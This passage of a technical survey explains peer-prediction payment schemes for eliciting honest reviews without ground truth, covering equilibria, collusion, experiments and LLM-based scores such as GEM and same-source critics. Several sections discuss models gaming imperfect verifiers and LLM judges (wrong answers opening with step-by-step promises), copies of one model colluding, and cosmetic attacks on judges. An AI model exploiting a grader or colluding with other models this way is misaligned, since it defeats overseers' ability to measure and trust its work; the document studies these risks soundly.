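The designer can count all three frequencies, which gives three equations with three unknowns. For the reviewers, the frequencies are 0.2, 0.08 and 0.044. Solving the equations shows that peers say "flaw" 60% of the time for one kind of argument, which makes up a fifth of the total, and 10% of the time for the other kind. Agreement among four or more peers adds no further information.

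The designer can't tell from the equations which kind is the flawed one. The same frequencies would occur if 80% of arguments were flawed and reviewers were wrong more often than right. The designer therefore has to know in advance whether more or less than half of the arguments are flawed. If the designer gets this wrong, the payment will reward inverted forecasts, and a reviewer who believes the probability is 0.6 will do best to report 0.4.

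If agents report only probabilities, Liu and colleagues randomly turn a peer's forecast into a verdict, so a forecast of 0.6 becomes "flaw" with probability 0.6. In the example, the added noise raises the error rates to 0.15 and 0.6, which halves the denominator. An earlier version of the work, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), also covers agents who report what they saw.

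With enough questions and agents, honesty is a dominant strategy if the questions are alike and each agent uses the same strategy on all of them. It is strictly best as long as the peers' reports are informative on average, even if none of them is honest. The number of questions needed can be large when findings are rare. Among 100 arguments, three given reviewers will all see a flaw in only about four on average, and the third equation depends on that count.

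### Tests on human forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human judgements whose answers were known. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from a 2018 forecasting competition and seven from studies at MIT. They scored each person without using the answers, then measured how well these scores correlated with people's true Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets. Witkowski and colleagues' proxy reached that level in at most six, the determinant score in at most two, and the peer truth serum and correlated agreement in none. The last three methods reward informative answers and aren't designed to reproduce a Brier score, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that theirs is better in general.

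The surrogate scores were nearly exact for good forecasters but understated the average loss of bad ones, putting it at about 80% of its true value. The forecasting datasets also suited the method, because the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions, compared with only 58% to 76% in the MIT datasets. Since Liu and colleagues rescored existing answers, the tests show how well the method measures accuracy, but not how people behave when it determines their pay.

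*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that uses surrogate scores to rate forecasts of whether published studies will replicate. The project gives more weight to forecasters with higher scores when it combines their predictions. Its researchers concede that without the true answers they "cannot claim too much about whether we have identified the real best experts".

### Mistakes the forecaster can predict

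The proof needs the reference's errors to be independent of everything the forecaster knows, once the truth is given. Suppose a forecaster believes an argument is flawed with probability p, but also knows that on this argument the chance of a false alarm is higher than usual by d₀ and the chance of a missed flaw is higher by d₁. Its best report is the expected value of t, which is

p + [(1 − p)d₀ − p d₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

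The second term is the bias. The denominator that removes the reference's average errors magnifies the ones that the forecaster can predict. If the designer uses e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.4, the best reports are:

| The forecaster's situation | Its belief that the argument is flawed | Chance that the reference says "flaw" | Its best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a flaw, errors independent | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
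| Saw a flaw, peers repeat 3 in 10 of its false alarms | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Saw no flaw, with the same shared errors | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Knows a step is sound but misleads 3 in 10 peers | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Knows a step is sound but misleads 6 in 10 peers | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Shared errors reward overconfidence, because when one reviewer makes a mistake, others make the same mistake more often than the designer assumes. In the last row, a reviewer who is certain that the argument is sound maximises its score by reporting that the argument is certainly flawed.

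Shared errors also corrupt the estimates. Suppose one in six sound arguments contains an unusual but harmless step that misleads 60% of reviewers, and the other sound arguments cause no false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate is still 10%, but the three equations now give a rate of zero. They also give a share of flawed arguments of one third, when the true share is one fifth, because the method counts the misleading arguments as flawed. Liu and colleagues accept this limit, and state that no mechanism can obtain honest forecasts without access to the truth if agents have side information of this kind.

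### Proxies for language models

Researchers who test language models as forecasters already score them against other people's forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws many of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until a question is settled, a model's score is the squared difference between its forecast and the site's crowd forecast of the previous day. The outcome later replaces the crowd forecast. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) also uses the squared difference, but measures it from the market's probability at the time of the forecast.

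The timing of the market price matters. A model that rightly forecasts 0.9 when the market price is 0.6 loses 0.09 if scored against that price, and would lose nothing by copying it. If scored against a later price, the model can do better than copying if the market has moved close enough to 0.9 by then. Copying is possible because some tests give the model the crowd's forecast, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the most powerful single input for market questions.

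Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same correction to train models on mathematics problems. An automatic verifier checks each answer, but it accepts some wrong answers (at rate e₀) and rejects some correct ones (at rate e₁). Instead of 1 or 0, the model receives a reward of (z − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁), where z is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. In one test, the verifier's mistakes depended partly on how the model formatted its answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training, 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards and 31.2% after training on the corrected ones.

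It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from removing the bias. If error rates are constant, a right answer earns more than a wrong one even without a correction, so the noise weakens the incentive but doesn't change which answer is best. A probability forecast is different, because uncorrected noise moves the best report from 0.6 to 0.4. Cai and colleagues point out that the correction cancels out under a common training step that rescales the rewards for each group of answers to the same average and spread. They skip this step when they apply the correction, and skipping it may explain part of the gain.

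Constant error rates are also unlikely when a model can learn what the verifier tends to accept. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that some LLM judges (language models asked directly to grade another model's answer) accept between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that open with a promise to solve the problem step by step. With a correction set for e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.4, a wrong answer that passes 35% of the time earns 0.5 on average instead of 0. Training reinforces whatever wording earns more, so the model can exploit this without understanding the judge.

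## Uninformative and coordinated equilibria

A reviewer whose peers aren't honest may earn most by copying them. Under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic payments, honest reviewers average −0.473 each, while reviewers who always say "no flaw" earn −0.163 each without reading anything. A member of that group who reported a flaw would get −0.511, so no member gains by switching. Under the peer truth serum, with R("flaw") fixed at 0.2, reviewers who always say "flaw" earn 5.0 each, compared with 1.25 for honest reporting. A member who switched to "no flaw" would get nothing.

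Reviewers can coordinate in four ways. They can all give the same answer every time, or all report the opposite of what they saw. They can base their reports on a cue that is easier to read than the argument itself, such as its length. They can also explicitly agree on a scheme in which members may have different roles and share the proceeds. The table gives the average payment, before subtracting the cost of effort, when all reviewers do the same thing. In the table, reviewers who use the cue report a flaw in only the longest fifth of the arguments, and length is unrelated to flaws.

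| Payment rule | Honest | Always "no flaw" | Always "flaw" | Opposite | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known prior, logarithmic | −0.473 | −0.163 | −0.916 | not an equilibrium | −0.313 |
| Peer truth serum, R fixed | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.00 | not an equilibrium | 2.00 |
| Peer truth serum, R counted from the reports | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | 1.68 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
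| Correlated agreement | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Determinant score, four arguments | 0.0064 | 0 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.1024 |

Prelec's original serum is missing from the table because, with α = 1, the scores of any group add up to zero. A group of honest reviewers therefore has the same average score as a group that never reads, even though reading takes effort.

### The same answer every time

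Correlated agreement and the determinant score pay only for agreement above chance, so constant answers earn less than honest ones. Constant answers also earn less under the peer truth serum if the designer calculates R from the reports, but the difference may not cover the effort of answering honestly. If the designer multiplies the payments by 40, as before, honest reviewers receive $50 and spend $10 worth of effort, while reviewers who always give the same answer receive $40 and spend no effort. Both come out $40 ahead, so the multiplier has to be higher than 40 for honesty to be the better choice. Even then, constant answers remain an equilibrium under all these rules.

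To remove this equilibrium, the designer has to compare each report with several others rather than with a single peer's. In the plumber example, a match pays $2.62 or $1.54. Honest customers average only about $1.40, because their payments are a mixture of these two amounts and the zeros they get when they disagree, so at least one of the constant answers must pay more than honesty.

In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings solve the plumber example with four customers. A good rating pays $6.29 if exactly two of the other three ratings are good, and a bad rating pays $12.37 if exactly one is. If all four ratings match, nobody is paid, but a customer who contradicts three matching ratings receives a token amount, so no unanimous group is stable. Honest customers receive about $1.82 on average.

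The same approach works for four reviewers of an argument. Suppose a reviewer earns $145 for reporting "no flaw" if exactly one of the other three reports a flaw, and $335 for reporting "flaw" if exactly two do. The designer also pays a few cents to anyone who contradicts three unanimous peers. Reading the argument is then worth just over $10, and honest reviewers average about $47, less than the $50 needed with a single peer. But the designer again has to know all the probabilities. Jurca and Faltings also rule out only non-random strategies, because ruling out random ones too would make the design problem much harder to solve.

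Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, include random strategies and prove that Miller and colleagues' method has between seven and nine equilibria when there are two possible answers. With the reviewers' logarithmic payments, it has seven. In one of them, reviewers never invent flaws but report only about two thirds of the flaws they see. This pays −0.390 on average, more than honesty, so constant answers aren't the only problem.

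They aim to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium without removing the others. They first choose payments so that honesty earns more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals. In the reviewer example, one of their formulas pays 1 for a match on "flaw", 0.343 for a match on "no flaw" and nothing for a mismatch. Honesty then earns 0.313, and the next best of these equilibria earns 0.299.

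Constant answers can still earn up to 1, so Kong and colleagues subtract a penalty from a reviewer's reward whenever all the others give the same answer. A reviewer's own report doesn't affect the penalty, so the penalty makes constant answers less rewarding without changing any incentives or equilibria. With 51 reviewers, the penalty is about 2.05, so each reviewer gets −1.05 if they all always say "flaw" and 0.305 if they are all honest.

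The group has to be large because honest reviewers also sometimes agree unanimously and then pay the fine. When an argument is sound, each reviewer sees no flaw with probability 0.9, so honest unanimity is rare enough only with about 36 reviewers. Kong and colleagues give an example that needs at most 30 agents, and note that with only two agents, no payments can make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

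### Opposite answers

If all agents reverse their answers, their reports contain as much information as honest ones, so no rule that treats the answers symmetrically can distinguish the two. The Bayesian truth serum, its robust version, correlated agreement and the determinant score all reward both equally.

To tell honest reporting from reversed reporting, the designer needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that most arguments are sound. Honest reviewers report flaws in 20% of arguments, while reviewers who reverse their reports do so in 80%. Payments based on a known prior use this knowledge. For honesty to be an equilibrium, "flaw" must become the better report when the chance of a peer reporting one exceeds some threshold between 0.15 and 0.40. Reversal is an equilibrium only if the threshold is between 0.60 and 0.85, according to the conditions that Kong and colleagues derive. These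 ranges don't overlap, so any known-prior payments that support honesty rule out reversal in this example. When the two answers are about equally common, the ranges can overlap, and the same payments may support both equilibria.

Reversal is less of a threat than constant answers because the reviewers would still have to read the arguments, all of them would have to reverse their answers, and under the symmetric rules they would earn nothing extra. A designer who can settle a single batch of arguments would also notice the reversal at once.

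### A cue that is easier to read

A shared cue is harder to deal with, because following it scores higher than honest reporting under every rule in the table. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, since reviewers who follow the cue give different answers to different arguments. Counting R from the reports doesn't help either, because "flaw" still accounts for one report in five.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. Their result covers any rule that calculates payments from reports alone, works with three or more agents, and doesn't depend on knowing how the signals are distributed. Suppose that under such a rule, agents could report either of two kinds of signal honestly in equilibrium. If one pays more, agents who can observe both will prefer it, but it may not be the one the designer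 wants. If both pay the same, honestly reporting the signal the designer wants is not strictly the best-paid equilibrium. If that signal also takes effort to observe and the other takes none, agents are strictly better off reporting the other.

Under Jurca and Faltings's payments to four reviewers, which do depend on the prior, reviewers who all read a cue in the same way earn nothing, because their reports are unanimous. But if they read the cue with some noise, so that their reports agree as often as honest ones do, they would earn the same $47 without reading the argument. No calculation from the reports could detect this, because the reports would have the same statistics as honest ones.

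The theorem shows that for every such rule there is some setting in which honesty isn't the highest-reward equilibrium. Honesty can still earn the highest reward in other settings, such as those where the only cues available without effort are weakly shared. This is unlikely for reviewers of long arguments, because two reviewers share so little information about flaws that they could agree more easily on almost any visible feature of the text.

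Language models have given human crowd workers a cue of this kind, because two workers who paste the same question into the same model will usually get the same answer, whether or not it is right. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models in text-summarisation tasks. Existing detectors look for statistical traces in the writing, so they don't work when workers answer by ticking a box.

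Zhang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement to this problem. The person who commissions the work also asks a language model the questions and groups them by its answers. The mechanism scores two workers by their agreement on one question minus their agreement on another question to which the model gave the same answer. A worker who copies the model answers both questions the same way, so the two terms cancel. If the reviewers' cue were exactly the model's answer, copying it would earn 0, while honest reporting would still earn 0.08.

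Models don't always repeat themselves, so the correction is incomplete. Suppose a model's usual answer is "flaw" for one argument in five, regardless of whether the argument is flawed, and each query returns the usual answer 90% of the time. Workers who copy the model earn 0.205 under ordinary correlated agreement and 0.096 after the correction, which is still more than honest workers earn. If the rate is 95% instead, copying earns 0.070 after the correction, which is less than honest workers earn. Honest workers earn more when their answers are more strongly correlated with each other than copied answers are, after allowing for the model's answer.

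Zhang and colleagues found this to be true in two datasets of subjective labels with five common language models, provided that the workers and the person checking them used the same model. The mechanism can then expose workers who copy the model or answer at random on some of the questions. It protects less well against a worker who forms an honest opinion and then mixes it with the model's answer. Ruling that out would require copied answers to be almost uncorrelated after the correction, and in the data they usually weren't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting such workers may take many checks against the truth.

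### Explicit agreements

Reviewers who can talk to each other can coordinate without a cue. Jurca and Faltings show that it matters when they talk. If reviewers share their findings after reading, each knows what the others will report. The best-paid report is then the same whether or not the reviewer saw a flaw, so no payments can make honesty strictly better in both cases.

If reviewers can agree on a plan before reading, payments can still make honesty a strict equilibrium, but some dishonest plan will always be an equilibrium too. In the example with four reviewers, three could always say "flaw" and the fourth always "no flaw". The three would get $335 each and the fourth a few cents, and none could gain by changing their report alone. The fourth would do better in an honest group, so the plan should fail if the reviewers can't share money. If they can share it equally, each gets about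 $251 instead of the $47 they would get by reporting honestly.

Jurca and Faltings get better results when only some agents collude and the rest are honest. If the colluders can't pay each other, a designer can often make honesty the best strategy for each of them, whatever the other colluders do. This is impossible once more than half of the agents collude, which matters when scoring a group of models that may be mostly deceptive. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, the cost rose steeply once colluders made up more than about a third of the group, which they regard as the practical limit.

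One person may also control several fake identities. The designer must then make the identities' combined payment highest when they report the right number of good and bad experiences, even if individual identities lie. In most of the random problems, one honest outsider was enough for this, though protection against large coalitions was expensive. Jurca and Faltings point out in their later paper that protection is impossible when one party controls every identity. Copies of one language model trained on a shared reward come close to this case, and some training runs have converged on a single answer.

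### The trick-or-treat experiment

People may not find a better-paid equilibrium even if one exists. Miller and colleagues thought honesty would be the natural choice, because raters can rarely communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

Players imagined themselves as children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. In one type, 20% of the sweets were M&M's, in the other 70% were, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid according to a table everyone could see. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds, couldn't communicate, and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each player received $1 plus a bonus equal to their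 average payment per round.

| Payments | Players | Payment when all give the same answer | Expected payment for honesty | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, matching on M&M's pays more | 3 | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% of games all "M&M's", at most 5% honest |
| One peer, both matches pay the same | 3 | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% of games all "gummy bears", under 4% honest |
| Three peers, unanimity is not an equilibrium | 4 | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% of games on a three-to-one split, 11% on random answers, none honest |
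| Three peers, unanimity pays little | 4 | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% of games unanimous, none honest |
| Flat payment | 1 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players honest throughout |

In the second version, both constant answers paid the same, and players chose gummy bears because these were slightly more common. In the exit survey, some said they had done so deliberately. The third and fourth versions used payments of the kind Jurca and Faltings had designed to prevent unanimity. These payments stopped most groups from settling on one answer, but didn't make the groups honest. In the fourth version, players earned $0.57 on average, more than they would have earned by being honest.

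The result is bad for peer prediction, although the experiment's design favoured a flat payment. Reporting the sweet took no effort, so players paid a flat rate had no reason to misreport it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that peer prediction may do better where honesty takes much more effort than guessing. They also note that playing repeatedly with the same partners can create equilibria that a single round doesn't have. The flat-rate players played alone and saw no one else's claims, so payment wasn't the only difference between the conditions.

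Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players that honesty was an equilibrium, although a real surveyor would. The instructions also stressed that either claim was acceptable. Weaver and Prelec's participants, who were told that honesty would earn them more, mostly reported honestly. But the repeated game may be the better comparison for language models, because training keeps adjusting a model's answers towards whatever has earned more reward, whether or not anyone explains the scoring.

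### Occasional checks and a flat payment

If experts can settle some of the questions, there is a simpler scheme. In their 2016 paper, Gao and colleagues propose checking a random share of the reports against a trusted evaluation and paying a fixed amount for all the others. Nothing then depends on the other agents, so honesty can be a dominant strategy. The share p of reports that the designer has to check satisfies

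p × (expected reward for an honest report when checked − expected reward for the best report without effort when checked) = cost of effort.

Suppose an expert can establish whether an argument is flawed. The designer pays $625 if the reviewer's report on that argument is right, and subtracts $625 if the reviewer's report on a second argument matches the truth about a third. Honest reports are right 84% of the time and would match by chance 68% of the time, so an honest report that is checked earns $100 on average. Reports based on the cue earn nothing on average. Reading costs the reviewer $10, so checking one report in ten is enough to cover that cost.

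Suppose the designer replaces the flat payment with correlated agreement payments, multiplied by 125 to cover the reviewers' effort. An unchecked report earns $10 on average if everyone is honest and $40 if everyone follows the cue. The designer would have to check 31% of the reports before honesty paid more than following the cue. Peer payments make the problem worse, because the checks must also outweigh what the reviewers can earn by coordinating.

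Gao and colleagues prove that peer payments never reduce the number of checks needed if reporting the cue would be an equilibrium, and would pay more than honesty, when there were no checks and reading took no effort. They show that every rule they know of within the theorem's scope meets these conditions if all agents read the cue the same way, the cue is unrelated to quality, and it makes every answer equally common. For rules that also require predictions, the scoring rule must also treat the answers symmetrically. Their comparison leaves out Miller and colleagues' method, Prelec's original serum, and Jurca and Faltings's payments, which need either a known prior or a very large group.

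Gao and colleagues count the checks but not the amounts paid, which is reasonable for course grades or points but less so for money. With one check in a hundred, the reviewers' stakes would have to be $6,250. Gao and colleagues also require honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. A designer who only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, and can persuade the agents to choose it, needs no checks under peer prediction.

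The main difficulty is that somebody has to be able to do the checking. Gao and colleagues had peer grading in mind, where a teaching assistant can always mark another essay. Two of them, Wright and Leyton-Brown, had already used a flat payment with checks in a large class over three years. Experts can likewise check some AI-written proofs. But reviewers must be unable to tell which arguments an expert could check, or they will read only those. If nobody can check any of the arguments, a flat payment gives reviewers no reason to read them.

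A few checks can also support peer payments instead of replacing them. Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos that arranges students in a tree. Teaching staff check the students at the top, and each student below is compared with peers in the layer above. If the checks are strong enough to make the top layer honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down the tree. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, provided every student knows their layer.

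## Scoring free text with a language model

A useful reviewer explains where an argument's flaw is and why the step fails, and a designer who reduces the review to "flaw" or "no flaw" loses most of this information. But no two reviewers write the same paragraph, so the designer can't count how often one text accompanies another. A single pair of reviews would also be too little data, since *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that an unbiased score for shared information requires at least four pairs of reports when the number of pairs is fixed. To score one pair of texts, the designer needs outside knowledge of how such texts relate, and since 2024 several groups have used language models to supply it.

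### Generative peer prediction

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) after any text. Multiplying these probabilities along a review gives the probability of the whole review. Lu and colleagues use this to supply the forecast that Miller and colleagues calculated from a known prior. They show the model one reviewer's text, instruct it to write as the second reviewer, and work out how likely it was to produce what the second reviewer really wrote. The first reviewer receives

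score = ln P(peer's review | reviewer's own review).

This is the logarithmic payment from the two-answer case, and Lu and colleagues call it the generative peer prediction mechanism. The designer doesn't need a prior or forecasts from the reviewers, and can score a single argument.

One of the two ways to estimate the probability of a peer's review is the token method, which feeds the review through the model and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities. This requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Before scoring, a language model rewrites the peer's review and the one being scored as short lists of points in a uniform style, so that shared wording raises the score less.

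The judgment method works with any chatbot. The chatbot splits the peer's review into separate judgments and rates how strongly the first review contradicts or supports each one, from −3 to 3. The score is the sum of the ratings, which are a rough substitute for changes in log probability. The method treats the judgments as independent and ignores everything the peer chose not to say.

### How accurate the model must be

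Honest reporting can still be close to the best strategy when the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose that, whatever a reviewer reports, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the peer's review and the model's distribution is at most ε. If the peer reads carefully and reports honestly, the model's errors lower an honest reviewer's expected score by at most ε. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, no other report can have a higher expected score than an honest report would have under the correct probabilities, so misreporting gains at most ε. Reading carefully and reporting honestly also has an expected score at least I − ε higher than not reading, where I is the mutual information between two honest reviews.

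For the two reviewers who report only "flaw" or "no flaw", I is 0.0276 nats. If the model estimated the chance of a second "flaw" report at 0.30 instead of 0.40, ε would be 0.023, which uses up most of the margin. Under Lu and colleagues' formula, the designer would multiply the scores by about 362 to cover $10 of effort, and the guarantee would still allow a reviewer to gain up to about $8 by reporting dishonestly. The guarantee is pessimistic here, since reading would still be worth 0.032 before multiplying, against 0.037 with the correct probabilities.

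Written reviews share much more information with each other than one-word verdicts do, but a model's predictions can be much less accurate for a whole page than for a single word. Nobody knows the true distribution of reviews, so a designer can't measure the model's error, ε, directly. Lu and colleagues call the assumption strong.

### Conditioning on a synopsis

A reviewer can earn part of this score without much reading. If a review merely makes clear that a paper proposes a machine-learning algorithm, the model will give higher probabilities to "training" and "loss function" in the peer's review. Lu and colleagues' second mechanism therefore adds a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, to the prompt:

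score = ln P(peer's review | reviewer's own review, synopsis).

The synopsis has already made the easy words likely, so repeating its content no longer helps.

The earlier example of arguments from a careless and a careful source shows the effect. A review that only names the source scores 0.018 nats higher than an empty one, because the source helps to predict the peer's verdict. Adding an honest verdict raises the score by another 0.022 nats. If the designer puts the source in the synopsis, naming it adds nothing to the score, but an honest verdict still adds 0.022 nats.

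The same step can neutralise a cue that reviewers might coordinate on, such as an argument's length, but only if the designer thinks of that cue. Kong and Schoenebeck suggested in 2018 that agents report the easy information separately so that the designer could condition on it, but an abstract makes that extra report unnecessary.

### Tests on papers and restaurants

Lu and colleagues tested the scores on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2020, and on about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They scored a real review against another review of the same item, made the first review worse, and scored it again. The table shows how often the original scored higher under the token method, where 50% would be chance:

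| Change to the review | ICLR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a review of a different item | 85% | 67% |
| Every other judgment deleted | 83% | 51% |
| Every other sentence deleted | 62% | 55% |

Average scores fell, as they should, in all 12 comparisons across the two methods and two datasets. The drop was statistically significant in all but one, the judgment method on Yelp reviews with missing sentences. However, the score of a single Yelp review is close to chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are harder to predict because they are shorter and more varied.

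They also replaced human reviews of papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time. Without a synopsis, the average score fell by 10.0 for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4. The human review scored higher than GPT-4's in 56% of cases without a synopsis and in 66% with the abstract as a synopsis. This supports the idea that much of what GPT-4's reviews had in common with human reviews was already in the abstract.

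These tests rescored existing reviews, so they don't show how people would write if the score determined their pay. Deleting sentences is also a crude form of cheating, and Lu and colleagues leave more sophisticated manipulation to future work.

### A benchmark with no gold standard

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted the method to compare models instead of paying reviewers. Their score, GEM, subtracts the probability that the peer's review had to begin with:

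GEM = ln P(reference review | candidate's review) − ln P(reference review).

The reference is another reviewer's text and need not be especially good. A long or unusual reference is improbable whatever the candidate writes. Subtracting the second term removes that effect and makes scores on different papers comparable. The subtraction doesn't change which review scores highest, because the candidate doesn't affect the second term. For the two reviewers, a "flaw" report scores ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69 if the reference agrees and ln(0.6 / 0.8) = −0.29 if it doesn't. The average score over many honest reports is the mutual information, 0.0276. Qiu and colleagues use a closely related gain in log probability to rank and train models.

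If one candidate's reviews are a noisier version of another's, the noisier candidate has a lower expected score, apart from an error of at most ε. This again follows from the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues assume that the candidate and the reference are independent given the paper under review, an assumption that fails if the same model wrote both texts.

The usual alternative is an LLM judge, which can score an answer against a list of criteria or choose the better of two answers. This requires no peer report, but the result depends entirely on the judge's ability and preferences.

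Xu and colleagues compared both kinds of score with an instructor's grades of A, B or C on about 180 student reviews of project proposals. Nobody was trying to influence the scores, and the GPT-4o judge agreed with the instructor somewhat better than the peer-based scores did. Its rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.54, compared with 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, the version with a synopsis. Without the rewriting step, GEM's correlation was 0.30.

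The judge did worse when Xu and colleagues altered reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023. The table shows how much each alteration changed the average score, in standard deviations. The score should fall after the first three alterations, which remove information, and should not rise after the last three, which add none.

| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
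| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o rephrases the review | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases the review | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Add meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

The judge was much more sensitive than GEM to missing sentences. But it rated a review that a model had invented from the abstract alone above reviews by people, who had presumably read the paper.

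Xu and colleagues then ranked 20 models as reviewers of the same 300 papers. Claude 3 Opus came first with a GEM score of 25.8, ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet (24.1), Gemini 1.5 Pro (22.8) and Mistral Large (20.4). GPT-4o scored 20.1. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is of historical interest. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the score measures something real.

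Several large models scored above the average human reviewer on GEM, and they still did when the synopsis was the abstract. When the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses stated in the paper under review, the human reviewers scored highest. Xu and colleagues explain that the models were good at restating points already made in the paper, which human reviewers often don't repeat. Whether people or models score higher can therefore depend on what the designer puts in the synopsis.

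The benchmark is meant to use new papers every year, so that the reviews can't be in the models' training data. The published ranking doesn't have this advantage, because the ICLR 2023 reviews were public before many of the tested models were trained. The benchmark also needs reference reviews written by people. Xu and colleagues point out that if every reviewer submitted a GPT-4o review, GPT-4o might unfairly receive the highest score.

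### Asking whether two texts have the same source

Shannon's mutual information has no upper limit, and a few very improbable matches can make up most of an estimate. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a bounded measure instead, the total variation distance between real pairs of texts and shuffled ones:

½ × the sum over all pairs of |P(x, y) − P(x) P(y)|.

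It lies between 0 and 1. For the two reviewers it is 0.08, the same as their expected payment under correlated agreement.

To estimate it for text, Robertson and Koyejo show a language model two responses and ask whether they seem to come from the same source. Half of the test is on pairs that do and half on pairs from different sources. The score is

share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1.

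A critic that guesses at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With one-word reviews, the best critic answers "same source" whenever the two verdicts match. It correctly classifies about 76% of pairs from the same argument and 32% of pairs from different arguments, so it scores 0.76 + 0.32 − 1 = 0.08. A worse critic scores lower, so apart from sampling error, the critic's mistakes can only understate the shared information. The method needs only the model's answer, so any chatbot can serve as the critic.

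They also prove a limit on what a designer can learn from a sample without assumptions about the distribution. Let N be the number of pairs, let 1/k be the extra chance of an unlucky sample, and let m = 2kN². No method can reliably certify more than ln m for Shannon's measure or 1 − 1/m for the bounded one. With 100 pairs and k = 10, the first limit is 12.2 nats, however much the texts really share, and doubling the sample adds only 1.4. The second limit is 0.999995, so the theorem rules out almost nothing for the bounded measure. The theorem covers methods that use only how often each pair recurs, whereas GEM and the critic use the text itself. It is therefore a reason to prefer a bounded measure, but it doesn't predict how well GEM or the critic will work.

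Robertson and Koyejo tested the critic on ten datasets covering translation, summarisation and peer review. GPT-4o-mini produced about 30 kinds of response to each item, some faithful and others lazy or deliberately misleading. The main measure is the probability that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad response, so 0.5 is chance. The critic scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on nine datasets. It beat an LLM judge built on the same model on nine of the ten, even though the judge could see the source text.

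Four cosmetic attacks on summaries of Reddit posts gave these results:

| Method | No attack | Changed letter case | Inserted tags | Padding | Inserted patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source critic | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| LLM judge with the source | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Generative peer prediction | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The critic was ahead of the judge before the attacks and stayed ahead under them, but it lost about as much as the judge when the attack changed the letter case. Its raw scores rose under every attack, so a bounded score can still be inflated. The choice of model also matters. When Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the study with Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with access to the source separated good responses from bad ones more clearly than the critic on both datasets they tried.

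### Shared topics, biased models and noisy wording

Two reviewers can write texts that are clearly about the same paper without having judged it well. On ICLR papers, faithful reviews had an average critic score of 0.901, lazy reviews 0.894, and reviews that misstated the results 0.893. The critic ranked a faithful pair above a mixed one with a probability of only 0.54, and the other methods did no better than chance. Robertson and Koyejo attribute the difficulty to how much of a paper a review leaves out. The question put to the critic is probably also part of the problem, because naming the theorem is enough to show which paper a review is about, whether or not the reviewer has checked the proof.

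The critic gave news summaries that invented a conspiracy theory a score of 0.62, almost the same as summaries written by people (0.64), so it was not detecting the fabrication. The judge did much worse, scoring the conspiracy theories 0.70 and the human summaries 0.23, even though it was given the article. Robertson and Koyejo state that their score "measures information shared with peers, not correctness".

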